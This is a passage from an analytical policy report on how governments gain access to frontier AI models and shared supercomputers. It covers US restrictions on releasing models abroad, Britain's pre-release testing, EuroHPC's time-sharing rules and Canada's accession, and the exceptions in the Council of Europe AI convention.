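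The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it private. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it relies on voluntary cooperation from developers and does not cover open models, which anyone can download. Chinese developers publish many of their strongest models this way. The framework can therefore delay British users' access to American models without affecting their access to these Chinese ones.

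The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, argues that the scheme is voluntary only in name because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. That is partly a guess about motives. Still, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, though a scheme without licences would not normally require approval.

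This is harder for a foreign government to deal with than an export rule, under which it at least knows which office decides and usually some of the grounds. Here it has to persuade a company, which then has to satisfy the White House under a framework that neither the public nor the foreign government can read. The June pattern recurred in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. The company said it was coordinating with Washington to extend access to international partners, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*.

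### What the EU, Japan and the UAE asked for

The EU asked for access to Mythos. On 1 July, the day after the controls ended, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic and had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a rival model, in the meantime, Axios reported. Chatham House presumed that the EU would regain its offer of access, but Regnier's wording suggests that it did not yet have Mythos.

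The Commission also had a delegation in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier said in advance that European law was not up for negotiation. The Trump administration dislikes the EU's AI rules, so changing them is probably the concession it would value most.

Japan's clearest gain came in June, when Japanese organisations were among those Anthropic admitted. Anthropic chose them because their software was important, so the Japanese government could not treat their places as a concession to Japan. Japan is also in the G7, but Reuters' sources did not say which delegations pressed for the trusted-partner scheme.

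The United Arab Emirates asked for a share in the decision. Its assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, wanted partners to apply similar controls alongside Washington. This was a much bigger request than a place in Glasswing, because it would have turned one supplier's law into something closer to a joint rule. There is no sign that Washington agreed. The UAE is not among the fourteen Glasswing countries that the Financial Times named, although the full list was longer. Its promotion under the chip rules came in the same summer, so a country can get favorable treatment from American officials on chips without getting it on models.

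### Britain's early access for testing

A government that tests a model before release needs access earlier than one that wants to use it, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, but only for a few people and a limited time. Britain has had more of this access than any other foreign government has publicly claimed. The British AISI tests new models through voluntary arrangements with the developers and has no legal right to see them.

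News emerged in late September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cited Politico. A senior American official said Washington wanted time to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

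The effects on Britain were uneven. The British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Mythos 5.1. The American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when Anthropic brought in the British institute and the US government during the same weeks before Fable's launch. Bloomberg called the request a change of policy.

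Washington had formally asked only to test models first. Whether Britain could still test them before release would depend on the developer's schedule. For example, a company might finish a model on 1 March and plan to release it on 10 April. If American agencies took their full 30 days, Britain would have ten days left, or none if the company released the model as soon as the American review ended.

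On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had withdrawn the request and that developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account published in the Straits Times, notes that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had commented, so the only evidence for the apparent reversal is the Telegraph's report.

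It is also unclear how the reversal fits with the unpublished framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published two days after the Telegraph's report, listed whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments as a question outsiders could not settle. If the framework does prevent sharing, Britain has an informal exception to a rule it cannot read. If it doesn't, the September request had no basis in the framework, and officials could just as easily make another. Britain has had a nuclear treaty with the United States since 1958, but its early access to AI models depends on companies' goodwill and on the US government not objecting.

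### What the network of safety institutes provides

In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Commission, met in San Francisco to launch an international network of AI safety institutes. They agreed to cooperate on research, testing methods and guidance, but the agreement gives no member a right to see another country's models or test results. In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so they did not need permission.

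If two institutes measure hacking ability in the same way, each can interpret the other's results, but a shared method is of little use to an institute that cannot get access to the model. The September request came from one member of the network and affected another, Britain, and the network gave Britain no grounds to challenge it.

A right of access would need to bind the developers or the government that controls them. The EU has a version of this right in its AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access to evaluate general-purpose models on the European market. That power helps least with a model like Mythos 5.1, which the developer may keep out of Europe.

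### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has a standing group of AI partners called Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use that dependence as leverage. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* (2025) lists the other founders as Australia, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Singapore and Israel, though some later accounts omit Britain. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, India, Qatar and the UAE had also joined by late June 2026.

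At the launch, the State Department listed frontier models and compute among the things partners would work together on "securing". This mostly means protecting them, along with the minerals, factories and power supplies behind them. Supplying models to the partners is a separate matter, as June showed, when membership did not exempt Japan or Britain from the ban on foreign nationals.

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. According to the State Department, they were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and Britain. A News, citing the Financial Times, reported that Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. It is not clear that they did.

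The full text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), is mainly a set of shared definitions. The signatories agree on what they mean by two things that need protection:

- *Sensitive technologies* include goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage.
- *Critical infrastructure* includes the ports, networks, energy systems and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend.

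They affirm that safeguarding both is "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and the security of AI.

The declaration does not guarantee anyone access to models or chips. The closest it comes is a line in the preamble recognising the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but a preamble line of this kind creates no entitlement. The declaration also sets no quotas or deadlines and offers no way to complain about a refusal. The signatories speak of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", which leaves the United States in control of its own export law.

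The agreed definitions may even help Washington refuse requests for Mythos. The model fits the description of sensitive technology well, since it is software whose misuse could threaten national security. Any signatory that requests it has already agreed that such technology needs protection. The signatory can cite the line on access in reply, but far more of the text is about protection.

Signing did little for Singapore's access to chips. The November chip rule, published the day after the ceremony, included a licence requirement for Singapore. A government might still sign because the working groups bring it into regular contact with American officials, and because staying out could look unfriendly when Washington next draws up a list. China's foreign ministry objected to the approach, saying that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA (2026).

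The declaration uses Trump's term "super intelligence" but makes one small exception in a footnote, which acknowledges that for some participants the phrase just means artificial intelligence.

### Security against shared testing and defence

The administration has two main reasons for making foreigners wait. It fears that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse the strongest models, whose capabilities CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared to nuclear weapons, as Sobhan reports. It also wants to repair American systems first. A model that finds flaws quickly is most dangerous in the weeks before anyone has fixed them, so a government may reasonably want to use those weeks to fix its own networks.

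Allied and American networks run much of the same software. If a German company maintains a program that hospitals in Ohio use, keeping the model from the company also leaves the hospitals exposed. Anthropic chose many of its new Glasswing partners because other organisations depend on their code. According to Baran, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected in June that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

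Chatham House doubts that the restrictions achieve much against adversaries either. It argues that they cannot fully stop powerful technology from spreading, and that blocking a model just before release does nothing to slow the development of the next one. Both points seem right, but even a temporary delay can be useful. Anthropic estimates that rivals will catch up in 6 to 12 months, so 30 days of exclusive American access takes up between a twelfth and a sixth of the head start. That is a tolerable loss for an ally if the wait ends on time. But foreign partners who were still waiting for Mythos 5 in July had no access date to plan around.

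Shutting out foreign testers is harder to justify than shutting out foreign users. A testing institute can work with a handful of vetted staff, and it may find dangers that American agencies have missed. The British institute is also much better funded than its American counterpart, so Washington loses testing capacity when it excludes the British. Chatham House adds that excluding foreign institutes weakens the evidence governments would rely on in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash involving AI. The administration says partners lose only time, because they get the models after the American review. But developers don't have to wait for the partners' tests, so they can release a model before partners have tested it.

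Restricting access also conflicts with another American aim. Helberg has said that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default", according to the Hudson Institute. After the June order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the same administration, said the strategy behind its AI export programme was "no longer relevant" to decision-makers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Some European lawmakers began to speak of an American "kill switch".

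On 3 December the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited American and Chinese restrictions on technology as a reason for Europe to invest where dependence is riskiest. The same day, eight large European companies pledged joint AI projects, including computing capacity from the French developer Mistral and the Dutch machine maker ASML, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Europe wanted its own AI industry well before June, so the directive was not the only reason for the projects. They will also take years, so a European bank that needs to find flaws in its software this winter still has to ask an American company for access.

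Many of the critics accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said so on the day of the order, but wanted a process written into law by Congress and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Neither proposal would by itself give an ally any rights, but both would let it see why it was refused access.

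The Federation of American Scientists has a more modest proposal that might help foreign organisations sooner. It wants NIST, the US standards agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. A water company in Denmark or a testing institute in Tokyo could then work out whether it qualified, provided the criteria did not include American nationality.

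## How shared supercomputers divide their time among members

Unlike foreign buyers of American chips and models, members of EuroHPC, the European supercomputer pool, have a published rule for what they get. A government that helps pay for a EuroHPC supercomputer receives computing time on it. The pool depends partly on the United States, since its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, runs on Nvidia chips, but no American official decides who may use it.

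EuroHPC's current founding regulation dates from 2021 and replaced a 2018 law. It sets the rules on membership, money and votes, and is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Amendments in 2024 and 2026 added facilities for AI.

### Members, associates and late joiners

EuroHPC's members are the EU itself, represented by the European Commission, 39 participating states and some industry associations. What a state can do depends on its link to the EU:

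- The 27 EU states are members by name, and only they can host a machine.
- Norway and Iceland are outside the EU, but the regulation lists them with the 27 and adds no further condition.
- Switzerland, Turkey, Montenegro and North Macedonia are members on condition that they are *associated* with at least one of three EU funding programmes. An associated country normally pays into a programme, and its researchers can then compete for the money.
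- Any other country associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, or with Digital Europe, which pays for putting digital technology into use, can apply to join.

An applicant has to contribute money, accept EuroHPC's statutes in writing, and explain how its national supercomputing strategy fits EuroHPC's aims. A government can check whether it meets these requirements. The Governing Board then weighs the applicant's "relevance and the potential added value", which leaves the board a lot of discretion.

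The Commission holds half of the board's votes. Admitting a member requires the Commission's vote and at least half of the participating states' votes, which are weighted equally for this purpose. There were 38 participating states before Canada joined, so Canada needed the votes of 19 as well as the Commission's. Only the Commission could have kept Canada out on its own. Albania and Moldova had joined shortly before as the 36th and 37th members, according to EuroHPC JU, the undertaking's own news service.

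States outside the EU have less influence over the machines themselves. Only EU states vote alongside the Commission on the plan for buying supercomputers and on who hosts them. A decision needs the support of 55% of those states, representing 65% of their population. The regulation also spreads the machines around, since a country that has won one must normally wait five years before bidding for another of the same kind.

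EU countries have more say over EuroHPC's rules than its other members do. EU ministers adopted the regulation, while a non-EU country like Moldova accepted it as it stood. Any member can propose an amendment, which the board may pass on to the Commission, but only the EU can change the regulation.

### How payments become computing time

The EU's share of a machine's time is proportional to what it pays, up to a limit that depends on the type of machine.

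| Type of machine | Most the EU budget can pay | Most time the EU can control |
|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputers and quantum computers | 50% of purchase and running costs | 50% |
| Mid-range supercomputers | 35% of purchase and running costs | 35% |
| Industrial-grade supercomputers | 35% of purchase cost | 35% |

A high-end machine performs at least a billion billion operations per second. An industrial-grade machine has stricter security and confidentiality for business users, and companies pay the rest of its cost. In November 2026, the board approved a call for tenders for such a machine, according to EuroHPC JU.

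For the publicly funded machines, the remaining time goes to the host country, or to a *hosting consortium* of states that share the cost. According to the regulation's preamble, the partners' contributions should determine their shares, but its binding articles only require the partners to agree on a distribution among themselves. They don't have to put it to a vote of the other EuroHPC members.

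A special term would be easiest to arrange within the consortium's share of computing time. For example, a consortium could give one partner extra hours in return for cheap electricity, and only the other partners would lose time. A host can also invite more states to join later if the Commission agrees. The EU's percentage stays the same, so a new state's time has to come out of the consortium's share.

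### A small contributor to LUMI

LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, cost roughly €200 million, including several years of running costs. The EU paid about half, Finland about a quarter, and nine other countries, including Estonia, Norway and Switzerland, covered most of the rest. The consortium of countries divides its half of the computing time according to what each country paid.

Suppose one of the nine paid €2 million. Its share of the whole machine would be:

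€2 million ÷ €200 million = 1%

LUMI has nearly 12,000 graphics chips, so 1% of its time equals running about 120 of them all year, or a little over a million chip-hours. The table compares this with two other ways of dividing the consortium's half.

| Rule for the consortium's half | Partner that paid €2 million | Finland, which paid about €50 million |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to payment | 1% of the machine, about 120 chips | 25%, about 3,000 chips |
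| Equal shares for ten countries | 5%, about 600 chips | 5%, about 600 chips |
| Peer review alone | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed |

With equal shares, the small partner would get five times as much time, which is what €10 million buys under the proportional rule. Finland would lose four-fifths of its time and have little reason to pay €50 million. A country thinking of joining would also do best to pay as little as the others allowed.

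Under peer review, experts would rank the proposals and the strongest projects would get the time, wherever they came from. A small country with one excellent climate-modelling group might get a lot of time in some years and none in others, which would make it hard for its government to justify the payment at home.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Elinor Ostrom's work to shared computing. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations, and found that in the ones that lasted, what members could take matched what they had to contribute. Schemes that let members take without contributing tended to be unstable. Her cases were mostly local and involved natural resources, so they are suggestive at best for a €200 million computer, but the LUMI arithmetic is consistent with her finding.

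EuroHPC combines two of the three rules. The small partner is guaranteed its 1%, and its researchers can also compete for time in the EU's half. If they won 2% of that half, the country's total would double.

Payment also determines votes on a particular machine. If a consortium funded a new machine in the same proportions under the 2021 rules, the small partner would have 1% of the votes on the machine's tenders and eventual disposal, and the host would have 25%. These decisions need at least 75% of the votes, so a host that paid slightly more than a quarter could block them alone.

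### What the EU does with its share

The EU's share of each machine has no national quotas. Researchers and public bodies apply through open calls, and experts review their proposals. Successful applicants pay nothing but must publish their results openly. Small companies can also get free computing time for their own innovation projects, and they don't have to publish their results.

Larger companies pay market prices for commercial work, which can take no more than 20% of the EU's share of time on any machine. On a high-end machine where the EU controls half the time, that limit is 10% of the machine's total time.

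Some users don't have to compete for time. The board can set separate rules for projects it considers strategic for the EU, such as Destination Earth, a digital model of the planet for forecasting extreme weather. The EU can also demand immediate access for health or climate emergencies, crisis management, or cases it considers essential to its security and defence. Security and defence use is an exception to the rule that EuroHPC's machines are mainly for civilian work, and only the EU can invoke it. A member state with an emergency of its own would have to use its national share or persuade the EU to make the request.

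The regulation does not limit how much time an urgent request can take, and it lets the board set the conditions. The board also monitors how much of the EU's time goes to each country. It can shift time between categories of user and propose training for users who are struggling to compete. EuroHPC's annual report must include the time each state used.

The two amendments added terms for AI companies. In 2024 the EU authorised *AI factories*, which combine an AI supercomputer with a data centre and support staff. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), the EU pays up to half the cost of the supercomputer, and start-ups and small firms have their own access conditions. A separate route helps start-ups because they usually can't wait through a long scientific review, and their proposals may look weak beside a university's.

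The second amendment took effect on 20 January 2026 and covers *AI gigafactories* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). These are much larger centres, and private investors are to provide most of the money. A late draft from the Council of the EU let the EU contribute by buying computing time in advance, worth up to 17% of the cost of building the computing infrastructure. For a gigafactory with €4 billion of equipment, that would be up to €680 million. The EU passes its time on to European start-ups, according to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026). The EU will have less control over a gigafactory as a customer than over a supercomputer it half owns, so the start-ups' terms will depend more on what it negotiates with the investors.

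### Canada's terms

Canada became the 39th participating state on 30 October 2026, at a summit with the EU in Montreal, according to OKDIARIO's *Es oficial* (2026). Its researchers and companies can apply for time on JUPITER, Europe's first machine to reach a billion billion operations per second, and can use the network's ten quantum computers and 19 AI factories. Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* reports that JUPITER ranks fifth in the world, while Canada's fastest machine ranks 95th.

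The only Canadian payment that Clubic mentions is €99.3 million over four years, or about €25 million a year, to Horizon Europe, a research programme that funds EuroHPC among other things. Canada has announced no contribution to a particular machine, so it appears to have no guaranteed share like the LUMI partner's 1%. Its users will compete with everyone else for the EU's computing time.

It isn't clear how much of this is new. Under the 2021 text, anyone in a country associated with Horizon Europe or Digital Europe has the right to use the EU's time on newer machines, even if that country hasn't joined EuroHPC. Canada has been associated with Horizon Europe since 2024, though only with Pillar II, which funds collaborative research, as RTTNews' *Canada Joins EU's Horizon Europe Program* (2024) explains. If partial association was enough, Canadian researchers could already have applied for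 JUPITER, and in October Canada mainly gained a seat on the board and clearer standing.

For the older supercomputers bought under the 2018 law, including LUMI, the 2021 text gives access to users in countries associated with Horizon 2020, the previous research programme. Canada was never associated with it, but OKDIARIO describes all twelve supercomputers EuroHPC has bought as open to Canadians. Opening the older ones to Canadians would require a later change to the rule or a decision by the board, which can admit users from any country in "duly justified cases".

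The reports of the accession don't describe Canada's voting rights or any security conditions. By default, Canada would have the same vote as Germany on admitting members and on the conditions for using the EU's computing time, but no vote on the plan for buying machines. It could vote on research activities only if they were funded by programmes it is associated with.

Canada may also be able to add computing power to the pool. It is building a public AI supercomputer under a programme worth 890 million Canadian dollars, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that the machine could become part of the European network. EuroHPC could not own the machine under the 2021 rules, which require EuroHPC's computers to be in the EU, but members can voluntarily connect national computers. ERA Portal Austria (2026) reports that officials from both sides had discussed European access to Canadian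 research programmes earlier in 2026. Offering time on its machine would give Canada a better case for a guaranteed share in return.

The deal does little to reduce either side's dependence on the United States. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called pooled computing one of the most obvious short-term steps for middle powers. But he said that while American companies build data centres that draw a gigawatt of power, no amount of cooperation would help without "massive buildouts", according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026).

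### Switzerland and Britain

Switzerland joined EuroHPC in 2019 and helped pay for LUMI. When the EU's new funding programmes began in 2021, it had no agreement to take part in them, so it did not meet the regulation's condition for Swiss membership. It rejoined as the 38th state only after completing its association with both Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, according to EuroHPC JU.

The regulation let a country that had helped fund a machine under the 2018 law keep its vote on decisions about that machine, even if it was no longer a member. The clause names no country, but it fits Switzerland so closely that the drafters probably had Switzerland in mind.

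The regulation lets organisations from non-EU members take part only in projects funded by a programme with which their country is associated. Swiss organisations are currently eligible under two programmes, compared with part of one for Canadian organisations. Digital Europe matters most for the hardware, since in 2021 it accounted for almost €2 billion of the EU's planned contribution of about €3.1 billion.

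Britain was also a participating state when Canada joined, according to UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*. It had joined two years earlier through its association with Horizon Europe, and the same rule ties its rights to the programmes it has joined. Britain needs the pool less than many members do. According to RAND's *AI ecosystems in the Netherlands and the UK* (2026), it plans to expand its AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and prefers to control the machines itself, whereas the Netherlands accepts that it will share the largest ones. A government with good machines at home can turn down poor terms, which gives it a stronger bargaining position than the Netherlands or Canada.

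### Security limits and loss of membership

EuroHPC's security rules mostly concern suppliers and owners. The board can restrict which companies may bid to supply a machine, and the 2026 amendment excludes "high-risk vendors" from the gigafactories, according to Open Future. The Commission's proposal for that amendment, which EU Monitor reproduces, also required the company coordinating a gigafactory to be headquartered in the EU and under European control. Canadian users will be able to buy or apply for time in a gigafactory, but under the proposal's wording a Canadian company could not run one.

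A state can lose its place in EuroHPC by failing to pay. The director has to notify it in writing and give it a reasonable period to make up the shortfall. If it still doesn't pay, the board meets to decide whether to expel it or take some other measure. The state has no vote until it has paid. The other members don't have to cover the gap, but they may still be worse off, because the Commission can reduce or suspend the EU's contribution when states fall short.

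The regulation does not automatically cut off a defaulting state's researchers, although the board could presumably do so as one of its other measures. A state that wants to leave gives six months' notice. These procedures are slower than the American order of June 2026, which ended foreign access to two models within hours, and the delay helps a research group halfway through a two-year project.

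### The Genesis Mission

The United States has a far larger pool of public supercomputers, which belongs to one government. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy runs. According to *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* (Kara, 2025), it links 17 national laboratories, federal supercomputers and private companies in a single system for AI-assisted research.

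In December the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. Sofi (2026) points out in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, an article in the magazine War on the Rocks, that all 24 were American. American companies can get access through a standard type of research contract that already has rules on intellectual property and security. The president's order has one sentence on foreign partners, about exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

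Sofi objects that this leaves out Britain and Australia, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, which has its own export exemptions. The pact's second part covers quantum computing, autonomous vehicles and military AI, and Sofi argues that only machines on the Energy Department's scale can train the models needed for this work. Without guaranteed time on the department's machines, the allies have to build their own, rent from commercial clouds under security terms negotiated for each project, or request time case by case.

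The evidence for a deliberate lockout is weaker than the article suggests. The department's first list of 24 partners, signed up in December, doesn't prove that foreigners are barred. For years the department has accepted foreign applicants to INCITE, a programme that awards time on its largest supercomputers by peer review. But INCITE is for open research, so an Australian team couldn't use it to train a model on secret submarine recordings. Sofi seems to be right that the allies have no established route for such secret work.

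Sofi proposes extending the company contracts to AUKUS governments in tiers. The US government would approve work on agreed defence priorities in advance, review exploratory projects one by one, and notify Congress of very large allocations. Models trained on an ally's secret data would stay under that ally's control. Sofi admits that the obstacles are serious. The United States and Australia don't recognise each other's security clearances, for example, and some Australians doubt that their data would remain theirs on American machines.

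The allies' access would also still be less secure than a LUMI partner's. A LUMI partner has its share because it paid for part of the machine, and the consortium can't reduce that share without renegotiating the partners' agreement. An AUKUS government with a research contract would have only the access specified in the contract, and only until the contract ended.

### Safety research and poorer countries

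The 2021 regulation sets nothing aside for AI safety research. A safety team in Prague or Montreal can apply for EuroHPC time like any other group. The board could in principle treat a large safety project as strategic and exempt it from the competition.

In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute began the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. It offers grants, along with cloud computing from Amazon, one of its backers, and its partners include Canada's safety institute. Reviewers award computing time based on researchers' proposals rather than dividing it into shares for governments. However, the supply depends on donors, who have no obligation to give computing time again the next year.

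Dividing computing time according to payment works poorly for countries that can't pay. EuroHPC has admitted Albania and Moldova, which are among the poorest countries in Europe, and their researchers can compete for the EU's share of computing time on equal terms. Researchers outside Europe mostly can't, although EuroHPC's board can admit users from any country in justified cases. The board has to consider the EU's interests when it does this, so a hospital in Malawi would need to show how helping it would benefit Europe.

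In 2024 a United Nations advisory body on AI recommended a global fund that would, among other things, help poorer countries get computing power. What a country received from such a fund would not depend on what it paid, so the time would have to be divided on some other basis, such as need, population or the quality of proposals, and each would favour different governments.

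## Exceptions in AI treaties, signed and proposed

States that sign an AI treaty accept limits on what they may do, unlike EuroHPC's members, who divide a machine's time among themselves. A special term in a treaty therefore usually exempts someone from a limit. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, makes most of its exceptions available to every party. Researchers have also proposed treaties for the most powerful AI systems, and some of these proposals would give the United States and China, or the United States and its allies, a position that few other states could claim.

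### The scope of the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Its ministers adopted the Framework Convention on AI in May 2024, after negotiations that also included the EU and eleven non-member states, among them the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. Parties promise to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 determines which activities the promise covers (Council of Europe, 2024).

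A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. If a city pays a company to rank applicants for social housing, the convention covers the company's software just as it would cover the city's own.

The rule for other companies is looser. A party only has to "address" the risks they create, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice and can change the declaration at any time. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) allows voluntary measures. If a bank uses AI to refuse loans, for example, a government could try to meet its duty by promoting a code of conduct. The duty remains, unlike under an opt-out, but each party decides most of its content.

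A party doesn't have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, the exception applies only to the extent that an activity relates to national security. For example, an intelligence agency's use of face-recognition software to track foreign spies could be exempt, but the convention would apply if the police used the same software to find shoplifters.

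The convention excludes defence unconditionally, although the explanatory report notes that other international law still applies. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit. They had less reason to exclude national security in the same way, and the exemption for it is weaker. A party is "not required" to apply the convention to its intelligence services, but may do so voluntarily.

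The treaty also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A ministry that tests a fraud-detection model on invented records would be exempt, but one that tests it on real benefit claimants probably would not. The exemption is harder to apply to frontier models, because a developer can give a new model to its own staff months before customers see it, and the explanatory report's commentary on the exemption doesn't settle whether that makes the model available for use.

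Two later articles contain narrower exceptions. EU members apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, as long as they respect the convention's purpose and apply it fully with other parties. A federal state can reserve the right to accept only the obligations that its constitutional division of powers allows. The convention would still bind its central government, which would also have to encourage its states or provinces to act. This reservation could exclude a good deal from the convention's obligations in the United States, where some states have passed AI laws.

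The treaty allows no other reservations, so a government that wanted a different exception had to get it into the text, where the other parties could use it too.

### Who pressed for the exceptions

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found that the public documents from the ten plenary sessions contain nothing about individual states' positions, and the drafting group met in confidence. Most of what is known about who wanted which exception in the negotiations comes from leaks and press reports.

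The United States led the effort to exempt companies. In 2023 its negotiators proposed that the convention bind only public bodies and let each government choose whether to extend it to companies, according to Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023). The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* describes the Commission as still preparing to oppose the American plan in January 2024. The Commission offered a temporary opt-out from some obligations instead, according to National Law Review.

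The two sides disagreed about whether the treaty should cover companies by default. The American version required governments to opt in, so companies would be exempt unless their government acted. Euractiv pointed out that this would spare governments the embarrassment of publicly announcing that they were exempting their companies from a human rights treaty, as an opt-out would require.

The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group, wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, urging him to oppose exempting private companies. Three technology industry groups responded with a letter asking him to reject binding rules for companies, according to SIIA's *Tech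 Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*.

The final text has neither default, because every party must declare a choice. The United States still got most of what it wanted, since a government can choose "other appropriate measures" without calling them an exemption. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* says the compromise let states "pick and choose", and attributes the compromise to the need to keep the support of Canada, Japan and the United States. The Commission kept a binding duty on every party to address risks from companies.

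The security exceptions seem to have come from Europe at least as much as from Washington. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, they arose because the Commission wanted the convention to match the EU's AI Act. The Act also excludes systems used only for national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state, according to an EU proposal reproduced by EU Monitor. EU governments would have had little reason to accept a limit from the Council of Europe that they had kept out of their own law. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, found that the Commission and the United States dominated the talks.

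Campaigners objected to both exceptions. Karine Caunes, CAIDP's European director, said in a CAIDP statement that the text did not fully cover the private systems with the greatest impact. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told SecurityWeek that the obligations were so broad and "fraught with caveats" that they might be hard to enforce. *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a paper from CINGO, the Council of Europe's conference of NGOs, started from the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member state must ratify. That older treaty applies to national security, but lets governments restrict certain rights on security grounds if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

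Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption". That is a little too strong, because a European intelligence agency that used AI for unlawful surveillance would still breach the older convention. But the AI convention would add very little. Parties must report on how they apply it to public bodies and companies, but not on what they have excluded as national security.

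### Declarations and ratification

The exceptions may have helped attract signatures. All five governments that threatened to stay out have signed, but none has ratified. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced on 15 May.

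The convention was therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if the fifth ratification came on 10 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

Only three signatories had declared how they would treat companies:

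- Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them.
- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which it did not specify.
- The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, so the Act largely determines what its promise means in practice.

Ukraine also excluded its Russian-occupied territory until it regains control there. Governments can wait until ratification to make the declaration on companies. The United States had not made one, so people outside the US government cannot yet tell what its signature would mean for American AI companies.

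### Staying out of a voluntary declaration

Because the convention leaves out defence, governments have discussed military AI elsewhere. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 attending states signed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but the United States and China did not.

The declaration was not legally binding, so a state could avoid all of it by not signing. By staying out, the two leading AI powers got what a carve-out would have given them without having to negotiate for it. They also took on none of the conditions that can come with a written exception. For example, a party that relies on the convention's security clause accepts that its activities must comply with human rights law.

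Some of the other 48 states may have needed more time, so the count doesn't show how many wanted an exemption. The United States may not have objected to the subject either, since in November it described an understanding with China that humans would take part in military decisions involving AI. Both governments may prefer a bilateral commitment that they control to one drafted by dozens of states.

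The 35 signatories made a public promise about their own forces but received none from the United States or China, whose military AI probably worries them most. A treaty could protect them by making its obligations depend on American and Chinese membership, but then either country could keep it from taking effect.

### Three proposals for frontier AI

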